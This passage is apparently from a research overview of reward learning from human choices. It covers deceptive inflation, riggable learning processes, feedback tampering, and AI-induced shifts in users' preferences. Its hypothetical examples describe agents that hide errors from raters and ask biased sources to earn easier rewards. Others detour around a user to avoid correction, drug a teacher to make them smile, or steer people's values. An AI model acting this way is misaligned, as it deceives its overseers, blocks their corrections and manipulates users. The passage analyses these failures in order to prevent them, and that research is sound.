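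Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the system looks better by making the rater overestimate its work more. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the system does worse work to keep the rater from underestimating it. For example, a student might spend a whole weekly meeting proving how much they did last week and leave no time to plan the next week. Lang and colleagues prove that if what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, and the policies that look best are not truly the best, the learned policy must have at least one of these faults compared with the best policy.

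Modelling the rater's belief helps, but it doesn't always identify the utility. In the installation example, a success message looks the same whether or not the assistant had turned error messages off. If the rater considers both cases equally likely, their choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. An average of 4 fits a value of 4 for each, but it also fits 14 with error messages off and −6 with them on. A system that inferred the second pair would hide errors even if its model of the rater were perfect. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change the best policy in the environment where the ratings came from.

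In four simulated cases, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, because the utility was still ambiguous. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But real raters don't hold a belief about every detail of a computer's state, so modeling what they expect about the few features they care about may be more realistic. Raters could also question the assistant about what it did, but getting reliable answers is an unsolved problem.

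### Training people to fit the model

A designer can change how people respond instead of improving the model of how they respond. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with people who compared short clips of a vehicle in a delivery game. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of reward modelling.) The researchers aimed to change how people turned their utility into choices without changing the utility.

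They compared two rules for judging a clip. The *partial return* rule adds up the points earned during the clip. The *regret* rule counts the points lost compared with the best possible play, so it also depends on where the vehicle ends up. Suppose each move loses 1 point, collecting a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. One three-move clip collects a coin but ends six moves from the goal, and another collects nothing but ends two moves away. The first clip earns −2 points and the second −3. If each vehicle then drives straight to the goal, their final scores are 42 and 45. At β = 1, a person following the partial return rule picks the first clip 73% of the time, while one following the regret rule picks it 5% of the time. Anyone who fits a reward model using the wrong rule will therefore misinterpret these choices.

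In three separate interventions, the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, trained people to calculate one of the two, or reworded the question. They changed the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage choices based on partial return, or to "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage choices based on regret. They also tested the training by having people learn a rule in one game and then judge clips from another. The last two columns give the share of choices that matched the target rule.

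| Intervention | Target rule | People (intervention/control) | Control | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | Partial return | 39/42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43/42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 10/10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 10/10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
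| Reworded question | Partial return | 9/9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 9/9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In every control group, people's choices matched regret more often than partial return, although most reward models assume partial return. This left less room to move people towards regret. People trained in regret also found it harder to concentrate in the new game than those trained in partial return, which may be why their training had no measurable effect there.

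Displaying the figures worked well, but the designer must already know the reward function to do it. Training and rewording don't require this knowledge. Rewording is the easiest intervention, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly moved people towards regret instead.

Most of the interventions also improved the learned rewards, but training people in partial return in the original game made the rewards worse, even though people's choices matched the rule more closely. The paper attributes this to a problem with identifying rewards from partial returns. Getting people to follow the assumed rule doesn't help much if the rule leaves the reward ambiguous.

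### Did the utility stay the same?

In these experiments, the researchers knew the reward function because they had taught everyone the points before asking for any choices. They considered whether the interventions had only taught people the points better. If so, the choices should have fitted both rules more closely, but in the main experiments each intervention's choices fitted its own target rule best. The researchers concede that better learning of the points could still be partly entangled with a shift toward the target rule.

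This check concerns how well people understood the game, and can't show whether an intervention would change what people want when they choose their own goals. Some people also followed a rule they didn't fully accept. When asked how often they agreed that the better path was the one their rule favoured, those trained in partial return gave an average of 4.2 out of 7, while those trained in regret averaged 6.3. Their choices showed that they could follow instructions, but would have misled a designer who wanted to know which path they themselves thought was better.

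With an ordinary assistant, nobody knows θ beforehand. Suppose users pick the long reply 73% of the time before being trained in how to compare replies and 50% of the time afterward. They may value length as much as before but no longer let it affect their ratings, or the training may have persuaded them that length is worth nothing. Both explanations fit the ratings perfectly, because the designer has deliberately changed the choice rule and has no separate measurement of θ.

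A designer could learn more by training a random half of the users and later observing what both halves choose in everyday use, without the special question. If the trained users still picked fewer long replies than the others, either their tastes or their habits of choosing would have changed, but the designer couldn't tell which. If both halves chose alike, a lasting change in taste would be much less likely, although a test with only ten people in each group could easily miss such a change.

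## What changes when the learner's own actions shape the evidence?

An assistant that picks its own menus partly determines what it will learn. If it offers mostly long replies this week, most of next week's evidence will be about long replies. Even if the person's utility stays fixed and the assistant knows the choice rule, this loop can mislead the assistant about θ and give it a reason to steer what it learns. But using earlier answers to choose the next question does not by itself cause either problem.

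### When adaptive questions are harmless

Let mₜ be the menu at turn t, cₜ the person's choice, and hₜ the log of all menus and choices up to that turn. The assistant's policy π picks each menu using only the log, plus perhaps a random number unrelated to the person. The probability of the whole log is then a product over turns:

P(log given θ and π) = Π π(mₜ given hₜ₋₁) × P(cₜ given mₜ and θ)

The policy's factors don't contain θ, so they cancel in Bayes' rule:

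P(θ given log) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(cₜ given mₜ and θ)

The assistant would reach the same belief if someone had fixed those menus in advance. θ affects the later menus only through earlier choices, which the log contains. This is why active inverse reward design can base each question on the previous answers without biasing its inference.

Suppose a system shows item A 900 times and item B 100 times because A happened to get more clicks early on. If people click each item half the time, A gets 450 clicks and B gets 50. A system that ranked items by total clicks would score A far higher and show it even more. But the likelihood depends on the click rates, which are equal. The uneven exposure only makes B's rate less certain, with a standard error of 5 percentage points compared with 1.7 for A.

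Averaging users' click rates can still give a wrong answer. Suppose every user has a 50% chance of clicking A each time, and the system shows A a second time only to users who clicked it the first time. Half the users then have a click rate of 0, a quarter have 0.5 and a quarter have 1, so the average is 0.375. Dividing all the clicks by all the showings gives the correct 0.5, as does maximizing the likelihood.

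Dividing the totals works here only because all users are alike. If half of them click A 80% of the time and the other half 20%, those who like A see it more often, and the pooled rate is 56% instead of 50%. The analyst can avoid this bias by giving each user a separate θ.

People's responses may also depend on what the system has already shown them. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a causal graph for a recommender system in which recommendations depend on all users' logged data. A user's rating can depend on their initial preferences, their own history and other users' ratings. The system's policy still cancels, but the choice rule has to include these influences. Otherwise, someone who gives a thriller a low rating because it is the sixth in a row will appear to dislike thrillers.

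### A signal missing from the log

The policy no longer cancels if it uses something that affects the person's choices and isn't in the log. Suppose a system detects people's moods from how they type but doesn't record them. People click 70% of the items they see in a good mood and 30% of those they see in a bad mood, whatever the item. The person is in a good mood 90% of the time when the system shows A and 10% of the time when it shows B. The click rate is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% for A and 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 34% for B.

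With z for the mood, the probability of one turn is now

Σ P(z) × π(mₜ given hₜ₋₁ and z) × P(cₜ given mₜ, z and θ), where the sum runs over the moods.

The policy is inside the sum and can't be factored out. An analyst who used the earlier formula with β = 1 would conclude that A's utility is about 1.3 higher than B's, although the item makes no difference.

Mood is an unobserved confounder here, but the operator's own system created the link between mood and menu, so the operator can correct for it. Recording the mood is enough, because both items have the same click rate within each mood. Recording the probability with which the system chose each item also works. If good and bad moods are equally common, the system shows A with probability 0.9 in good moods and 0.1 in bad ones. Dividing each click on A by the probability of showing A gives

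0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 / 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 0.35 + 0.15 = 50%

and the same calculation gives 50% for B. This requires overlap. If the system never showed A to people in bad moods, there would be no such clicks to reweight.

### Two graphs for a learned reward

Correct inference isn't enough if the assistant also earns reward according to what it infers. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. The agent follows a policy π in an environment μ, which includes the people who answer its questions. It doesn't know μ but has a prior over the possibilities. By the end it has a complete history h of actions and observations. A *learning process* is any rule that gives the probability of each reward function R after each complete history. The agent looks for the policy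 with the highest value of

Σ P(h given π) × Σ P(R given h) × R(h)

where the sums run over histories and reward functions. The history affects this value in two ways, because it determines both what the agent achieved and which reward function applies to it.

In the causal graph of such an agent, arrows run from the policy to the history and from the history to R. This makes the learned reward a descendant of the policy, so the agent may be able to change it. In the graph that Armstrong and colleagues recommend, the arrow into R comes from the environment, and no path leads from the policy to R. The agent can learn about R from the history but can't change R through it. CIRL has this structure, since nothing in the game causes θ.

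A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if some fixed rule P(R given μ) satisfies, for every reward function and history,

P(R given h) = Σ P(R given μ) × P(μ given h), where the sum runs over environments.

Learning the reward then amounts to learning facts about the environment.

A process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the agent's actions can't change the expected value of the reward function it will end up with. (To average reward functions, average the scores they give to each history.) When there are only two possible reward functions, this means the agent can't raise the expected probability of either one.

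Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The belief P(μ given h) doesn't depend on the policy that produced h, because the policy cancels just as it does with adaptive questions. The average of these beliefs over all the histories a policy might produce equals the prior P(μ). The expected probability of R is therefore Σ P(R given μ) × P(μ), which doesn't depend on the policy π. *Learning and manipulating learning* calls this property conservation of expected evidence. An agent that expects a question to move its belief in a particular direction should already have adjusted that belief.

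### Asking a parent

Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child, or a robot, that doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. It asks one parent and treats the answer as settling which reward function is correct. The banker reward function is easier to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor one yields 1. Whether the robot can manipulate this process depends on its prior beliefs about its parents.

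| Prior belief | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

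If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career they favour, and asking either of them reveals it. If they disagree and the robot knows what each will say, it can choose its own reward by choosing whom to ask. It asks its mother, because her answer lets it earn 10 rather than 1.

When all four combinations are equally likely, the robot can't shift the odds, but no fact about the parents determines the reward. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Hearing "banker" from the mother leaves this world possible and makes the robot certain of the banker reward, so the rule P(R given μ) would have to assign the banker reward to this world. Hearing "doctor" from the father also leaves it possible, so the rule would have to assign it the doctor reward as well, and no rule can assign both to the same world.

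Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggests comparing an uninfluenceable process to a treatment that has no effect on anyone, and an unriggable one to a treatment whose average effect is zero. If the learner can ask either parent, and the four combinations of their possible answers are equally likely, the choice of parent changes the answer half the time, but the changes in each direction cancel.

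A riggable learning process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse than an alternative under every reward function it might learn. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes an agent that can either ask someone whether they want to try heroin or just give it to them. If it gives them heroin, it sees their ecstatic look and learns a reward function that assigns 5 to giving and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person says no, and it learns a reward function that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. Asking is better by 2 under both functions, but the agent gives the heroin because doing so yields a reward of 5 under the function it then learns, while asking yields only 1.

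Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. They also prove that every riggable process leads to such a loss under some relabelling of its reward functions.

### When steering cancels on average

An unriggable process can still produce the opposite of what its designer intended. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions for white and black, so that it will earn 1 if its side loses. Each reward function has a 50% chance with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

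Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after each history, so the two lead to the same best behaviour. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that has already decided on the robot's career and speaks through whichever parent the robot asks. The robot hears "banker" or "doctor" with the same probabilities as when the four combinations are equally likely, but the answer now depends on a fact that the robot can't change.

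The theorem doesn't guarantee that unriggable processes are safe, because the equivalent process may depend on facts unrelated to what anyone wants. The ghost can be left out, but then at least one world needs a strange reward function. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, the reward in the world where both parents would say "banker" is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, which neither parent would recognise as their advice.

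The balance is also easily upset. Suppose the robot reads its mother's diary and now thinks she is 90% likely to say "banker", but still thinks its father is 50% likely to. Asking her has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, while asking him has an expected reward of 5.5. The process has become riggable because the robot learned something true. A ghost's diary would not cause this problem, because it would change both parents' expected answers equally.

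### What the parent would have said

Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues explain how with instructions in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write its own. If the agent must maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. Formally, the designer picks a fixed default policy d and defines

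P(R given μ) = Σ P(h given d and μ) × P(R given h), where the sum runs over complete histories.

The agent's real policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, but the agent can still use everything it observes to work out what would have happened under d.

The researchers tested this on a small grid. The robot starts with its father one step west, its mother two steps east, a pile of money one step north and a stethoscope one step south. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward, and each step costs 0.1. A standard robot gives each reward a probability of one half until it first visits a parent, then adopts the reward that parent names. A counterfactual robot's reward is whatever the mother would say if it followed the default policy of walking to her. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and trained each robot 1,000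 times.

| Prior belief | Standard robot's best plan | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual robot's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Visit the father, then follow his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
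| The parents agree | Visit the father, then follow his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard robot already knows what its mother will say, but it walks over to hear her answer because only hearing it changes the robot's reward. The counterfactual robot goes straight to the money. In the second row, the standard robot knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor. It avoids them both because the money still counts for half its full value until it asks.

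These results depend on whose answer is correct. If the father's were correct and all four combinations were equally likely, the standard robot's true reward would be 5.2 and the counterfactual robot's only 2.25. A counterfactual prevents the robot from choosing whom to ask in order to get a more rewarding answer, but the designer still has to choose the right person to ask.

### Bias, steering and refusal

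The unrecorded mood gives the learner a false belief about θ, and the learner gains nothing from the error. The robot that asks its mother because she will say "banker" may have no false beliefs. It predicts both parents' answers correctly and exploits a rule that lets it choose its own reward. The robot that avoids its parents also predicts their answers correctly, but it stays uncertain to keep a reward that is easier to earn.

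An operator would need different tests for these failures. Biased inference leads to wrong predictions when the operator draws menus at random, so a small randomised trial can expose it. Steering and refusal to learn might not affect predictions at all, so the operator would need to check whether the agent seeks out or avoids questions according to how easy the likely answers are to satisfy. An agent with an uninfluenceable process may also skip a question because asking takes too much effort, but not because the likely answer would be hard to satisfy.

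The remedies differ too. Recording people's moods wouldn't make the second robot ask its parents, and a counterfactual reward wouldn't correct for the missing moods, because the system would use the same misleading log to work out what people would have chosen.

### Tampering with feedback

*Feedback tampering* occurs when an agent improperly influences the feedback that trains its reward function. In the diagram for reward modelling, a path runs from the assistant's actions through the person's feedback to the reward, so the assistant may gain by changing the feedback. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which an agent collects rocks or diamonds for a user who wants diamonds. An expert has already told the agent that the user wants diamonds, but a fool, if asked, always says "rocks". The agent has two moves and gets a reward of 1 each time it collects the item favoured in the most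 recent feedback. It always finds a rock when it looks for one, but finds a diamond only 25% of the time.

Looking for diamonds twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 on average. Asking the fool and then collecting a rock earns 1, so an agent that maximises this reward asks the fool. An agent that infers θ directly doesn't ask the fool, provided it knows the fool says "rocks" whatever the user wants. The fool's answer is then equally likely under every θ, so Bayes' rule leaves the agent's belief unchanged.

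Everitt and colleagues show that the only reason such an agent could have to influence the feedback is to make it more informative about θ. The result assumes that the feedback affects the world only through the agent's actions, carries information only about θ, and doesn't enter the reward directly. Wanting more information is usually good, but it could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force.

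Another solution is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function. Asking the fool and collecting a rock then earns nothing, since the agent currently values diamonds. But this can give the agent a different reason to refuse to learn. Suppose its current reward function wrongly favours rocks, and the user will correct it if the agent walks past. An agent that foresees how the correction will change its later actions takes a detour around the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that instead plans as though its current reward function will guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction. However, it doesn't prepare for corrections either, so it may do something irreversible just before one arrives.

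Everitt and colleagues also consider counterfactual feedback. The agent predicts what the user would have said if the agent had followed a safe policy, such as one that never goes near the fool. It can take that feedback at face value, so the designer doesn't have to describe how people respond to manipulation. However, the agent needs a causal model good enough to predict the feedback, and it may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the safe policy.

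An operator with many users could measure some of this feedback instead of predicting it. Suppose the operator assigns a random tenth of users to a fixed, simple assistant and trains the reward model only on those users' choices. The main assistant then can't change its reward by influencing its own users, unless they influence the users in that tenth.

### Who decides what counts as evidence?

Uninfluenceable learning needs a rule, written before learning begins, that connects facts about the environment to the reward. Armstrong and colleagues concede that this requires that "much be sorted out rigorously in advance". Even a robot that asks its parents needs definitions of "asking" and "parent". They add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. These constraints are a serious objection to uninfluenceable learning, because designers often discover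 what they omitted only by watching a system behave badly.

The rule also has to cover everything the agent might do. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns reward for admitting users who are entitled to enter, and that checks entitlement by asking for a password. If the bot can also send messages of its own, it can tell people the password and then ask them for it. A correct password is good evidence of entitlement as long as only entitled users know it, but not after the bot has given it away. The designer's model of the evidence would have to account for this, and a model written before the bot could send its own messages probably wouldn't.

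If the rule is wrong, an agent can become confident of the wrong θ without any tampering. Suppose the agent collecting rocks and diamonds believes that the expert and the fool are each right 80% of the time. The expert's answer raises the agent's probability that the user wants diamonds from 0.5 to 0.8, and the fool's answer brings it back to 0.5. If the agent then asked the fool several more times and treated each answer as independent, it would become nearly certain that the user wants rocks.

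Uninfluenceable learning also doesn't guarantee that the agent learns about the right thing. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and meets two guards, one of whom always lies. Asking a guard at random and believing the answer meets the formal definition of a proper learning process, even though the guard may be the liar. The AI can manipulate the seemingly better process of first working out which guard is truthful. If it accepts an answer only once it is sure who the truthful guard is, it can avoid an unwelcome answer by never becoming sure.

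The alternatives to specifying the evidence in advance are not obviously better. A riggable process also has a rule for turning histories into rewards, and the agent's actions can exploit it. Every method for inferring θ from choices has to assume a choice rule, and the interactive loop adds the requirement that this rule remain correct when the agent influences the answers. That is much more feasible for an assistant that can only offer pairs of replies than for one that can send people any message it likes. A commenter on *Uninfluenceable agents* suggests that some of people's values form only through later reflection. If so, the objection to specifying the evidence in advance is harder to answer, because there would be no fact about those values at the start for the rule to identify.

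Designers can also leave themselves a way to correct the learning rule. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that plans as though its current rule will never change, so it has no reason to prevent people from changing it. This agent has somewhat less foresight than an uninfluenceable learner because it doesn't prepare for changes to the rule, but people can still correct mistakes in the original specification.

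An agent may have a reason to influence a person even when nobody can influence its reward function. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Koen Holtman imagines an agent whose reward function is fixed from the start as the amount its teacher smiles. The agent can't rig the learning process, because there is nothing left to learn, but it can get more reward by giving the teacher a drug that makes them smile.

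## Can utility be inferred if the interaction changes it?

Someone who reads an assistant's long replies for months may come to value long replies more, whereas a drug that makes a teacher smile needn't change what the teacher values. When the interaction changes a person's values, there is no single θ to infer, so we replace θ with a sequence θ₁, θ₂, and so on, one for each turn. We also need a *change rule*, which gives the probability of each next θ from the current θ, the menu and the choice. With this rule, θ is no longer exogenous in the graph sense.

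If the assistant picks menus using only the log, its policy still cancels, as it does with adaptive questions. What remains is the probability of the choices:

The likelihood of the observed choices is Σ P(θ₁) × Π P(cₜ given mₜ and θₜ) × P(θₜ₊₁ given θₜ, mₜ and cₜ), where the sum runs over every possible sequence of utilities.

It is still possible to infer utility when the interaction changes it, but the observer needs to know how the person's utility changes as well as how the person chooses. An observer who is wrong about one can easily draw a false conclusion about the other.

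### One rise, three explanations

Suppose an assistant's users are all alike and β = 1. They pick the long reply 50% of the time in the first week and 73% in the eighth, so the average advantage of a long reply has risen from 0 to 1. At first, an accurate long reply is worth 3 more to them than a short one and an inaccurate one is worth 1 less. They think 25% of long replies are accurate, which gives an advantage of 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0. At least three changes would produce the rise:

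| What changed | How | New advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Users come to enjoy length itself, which adds 1 to every long reply | 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 0 = 1 |
| Belief | Users come to think that 50% of long replies are accurate | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 |
| Menu | The assistant writes clearer long replies, each worth 1 more, but the log records only length | 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 0 = 1 |

All three cases produce the same log, but the operator should not treat them the same way. For example, if the users' new belief is false, the assistant is misleading them, and giving them more long replies would make things worse.

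A system can predict its users' preferences accurately and still have changed them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that assumes fixed preferences while its users' preferences drift towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions, it still learns the population's preferences, which it has helped to form. Recommenders that experiment less and rely more on what they have already learned can polarise their users.

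### Data that would separate them

The operator could show users an *identical menu*, the same stored pair of replies, in the first and eighth weeks. If they still pick the long reply half the time, the rise came from changes in the menus. Memory can spoil any test that repeats a menu, and a second reading of a joke or a piece of news is rarely worth as much as the first.

A *randomised comparison group* shows whether the assistant caused the change. Suppose a random half of users get an assistant that writes mostly short replies, and both halves see the stored pair in the eighth week. If both halves pick the long reply 73% of the time, something else probably caused the change, perhaps the time of year. The comparison assumes that the two groups don't influence each other and that similar people drop out of each.

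*Follow-up after exposure ends* helps separate a lasting change from a passing mood. It assumes the groups have similar experiences in the meantime. This assumption can fail if people who have acquired a taste for long replies look for them elsewhere.

Even all three together don't separate belief from utility, because a change in either can last. To separate them, the operator could tell everyone that 25% of long replies are accurate. In the example, the share of long picks would return to 50% if users' beliefs had changed and stay at 73% if their utility had changed. This test works only if users trust the figure and no belief other than the one about accuracy matters.

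### Four weeks with a friendlier AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of a language model. The versions, made by adjusting the model's internal activations, ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed their own wellbeing or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

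The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How likeable it was, average over the month | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
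| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The last figure is adjusted for people's initial intentions (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). The moderately warm version had the largest effect. Discussing wellbeing instead of policy also raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points.

In a separate study, 1,506 people talked to one of the versions only once. A month later, those who had talked to a warm version were not significantly more likely to want AI companionship. This suggests that repeated conversations matter, although Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two studies at random.

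The experiment shows that a month with a warmer AI changed what people said they would do, but it is much weaker evidence that their utility changed. "Likeable" and "engaging" are ratings of the AI, and answers to the companionship question are people's forecasts of their own behaviour. For one measure, participants did have to give something up. They could spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. But the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

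People's beliefs changed too. The warm versions raised ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11 points and belief that it really is conscious by about 5 points. Someone who comes to think an AI has feelings may want its company more without valuing company any differently.

Over the month, people also came to rate the warm versions as less engaging but grew sadder about parting from them. An observer who inferred θ from the engagement ratings would conclude that the AI was becoming less valuable to people, while one who inferred it from their sadness would conclude the opposite. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly be a reaction to the study ending. The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

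Two experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) also found shifts that beliefs could explain. One randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Over three weeks, people preferred asking friends and family for advice to asking the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The sycophantic AI group was also less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent about as much time with others. In the other experiment, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI led people to expect that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. This belief about the alternative to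 the AI could make the AI more attractive even if people's values stayed the same.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them a partner at random. Five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose it again, whether or not they had wanted it at first. But participants had expected humans to be more supportive on average, and expectations about support strongly predicted their first choices, so the change may have been because the AI was better than they expected. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

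### Forecasting a shift before it happens

A trial detects a shift only after it has happened to someone. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes using old logs to forecast how a new recommender would change people. The method assumes the choice rule is known and learns the change rule. A neural network estimates a user's next θ from their past menus and choices. The choice rule turns that estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training compares the prediction with what the user picked. To test a new recommender, the method generates the recommender's next menu, simulates the user's choice, adds both to the history and repeats.

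The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Users chose less randomly when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users towards those preferences. One recommender maximised engagement over the whole interaction, scored by users' preferences at the time. Another was also rewarded for items that users would have valued under two other sets of preferences: their initial ones, and the ones they would have developed with a recommender that picked at random. The table shows scores for the items that users chose.

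| Preferences used for scoring | Engagement only | With the two added terms |
|---|---|---|
| Those at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The recommender that maximised engagement gave users nothing of value, judged by their initial preferences. A second recommender avoided this but got about 30% less engagement. Its total was higher, but it was trained to maximise that total, so the higher total is not independent evidence in its favour.

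Those recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which with real people would mean experimenting on them. When Carroll and colleagues trained both kinds inside the learned model, the true total was 3.36 for the engagement-only recommender and 15.52 for the one with the added terms, so the terms still helped. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the harmful engagement-only recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

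The estimates of θ remained fairly accurate when the assumed choice rule was somewhat wrong. However, the researchers expect real people's preferences to change through their beliefs about the world, which would require a larger and more varied dataset. If the choice rule doesn't include such beliefs, the method may attribute the effects of a changed belief to θ. The comparison with random recommendations also needs care, since a random feed influences people too. Ideally, the researchers would compare users with people who could see all the content and choose freely, but no such people exist.

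Leaving out the change rule can make a safety measure useless. In Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, a user clicks on a recommendation with probability p and otherwise looks elsewhere, where a fraction q of what they choose is harmful. A designer who gives harm a weight w maximises

p − w(1 − p)q

If tastes are fixed, so is q, and the expression rises with p however large w is. The best recommendations are then those that get the most clicks, with or without the penalty. If recommendations change tastes, they also change q, and the recommendations that get the most clicks now may make harmful content more appealing later.

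### Which utility should count?

An assistant that knew exactly how θ changes would still not know which θ to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, which adds a set of possible θs to the ordinary Markov decision process. The system's actions affect both the next state and the next θ. Each θ has its own reward function, which can score any action, including one taken while the person had a different θ. θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because existing methods for learning rewards don't separate them.

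In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. His ordinary self values doing nothing at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he values doing nothing at −100 and being shown them at 100. Suppose Bob starts as his ordinary self and the interaction lasts three turns.

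| Utility that scores each turn | Never show | Always show | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 | −300 | Never |
| Current | 30 | 100 | Always |
| Final | 30 | 300 | Always |
| The one he would have had without the system | 30 | −300 | Never |
| Current, looking only one turn ahead | 10 | −100 | Never |
| One chosen in advance as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |

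Under the current-utility objective, always showing conspiracy theories gives a reward of −100 on the first turn and 100 on each of the next two. The total over two turns is 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing, so influencing the person gives a higher total only if the interaction lasts at least three turns. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible utilities and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, maximising this objective means changing the person whenever the interaction is long enough.

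The current-utility objective also requires comparing the sizes of one person's utilities at different times. Choices can't determine this comparison, which is as hard as comparing the utilities of two people. If we divide converted Bob's utilities by 10 and multiply his β by 10, he makes exactly the same choices. But the total for always showing him conspiracy theories becomes −100 + 10 + 10 = −80, and the best policy is never to show them.

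The other objectives also have problems. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist at the start, serving his initial utility would mean keeping him one. Serving initial utility can also still give a system a reason to influence someone. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. Looking only one turn ahead doesn't prevent clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later.

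The remaining two of the paper's eight objectives are more cautious. One optimizes for current utility but forbids any change to it that would not have happened without the system. The other requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing under every θ the person could come to have. For Bob, doing nothing is optimal under both. Both would also rule out much of what people want from a tutor or a therapist.

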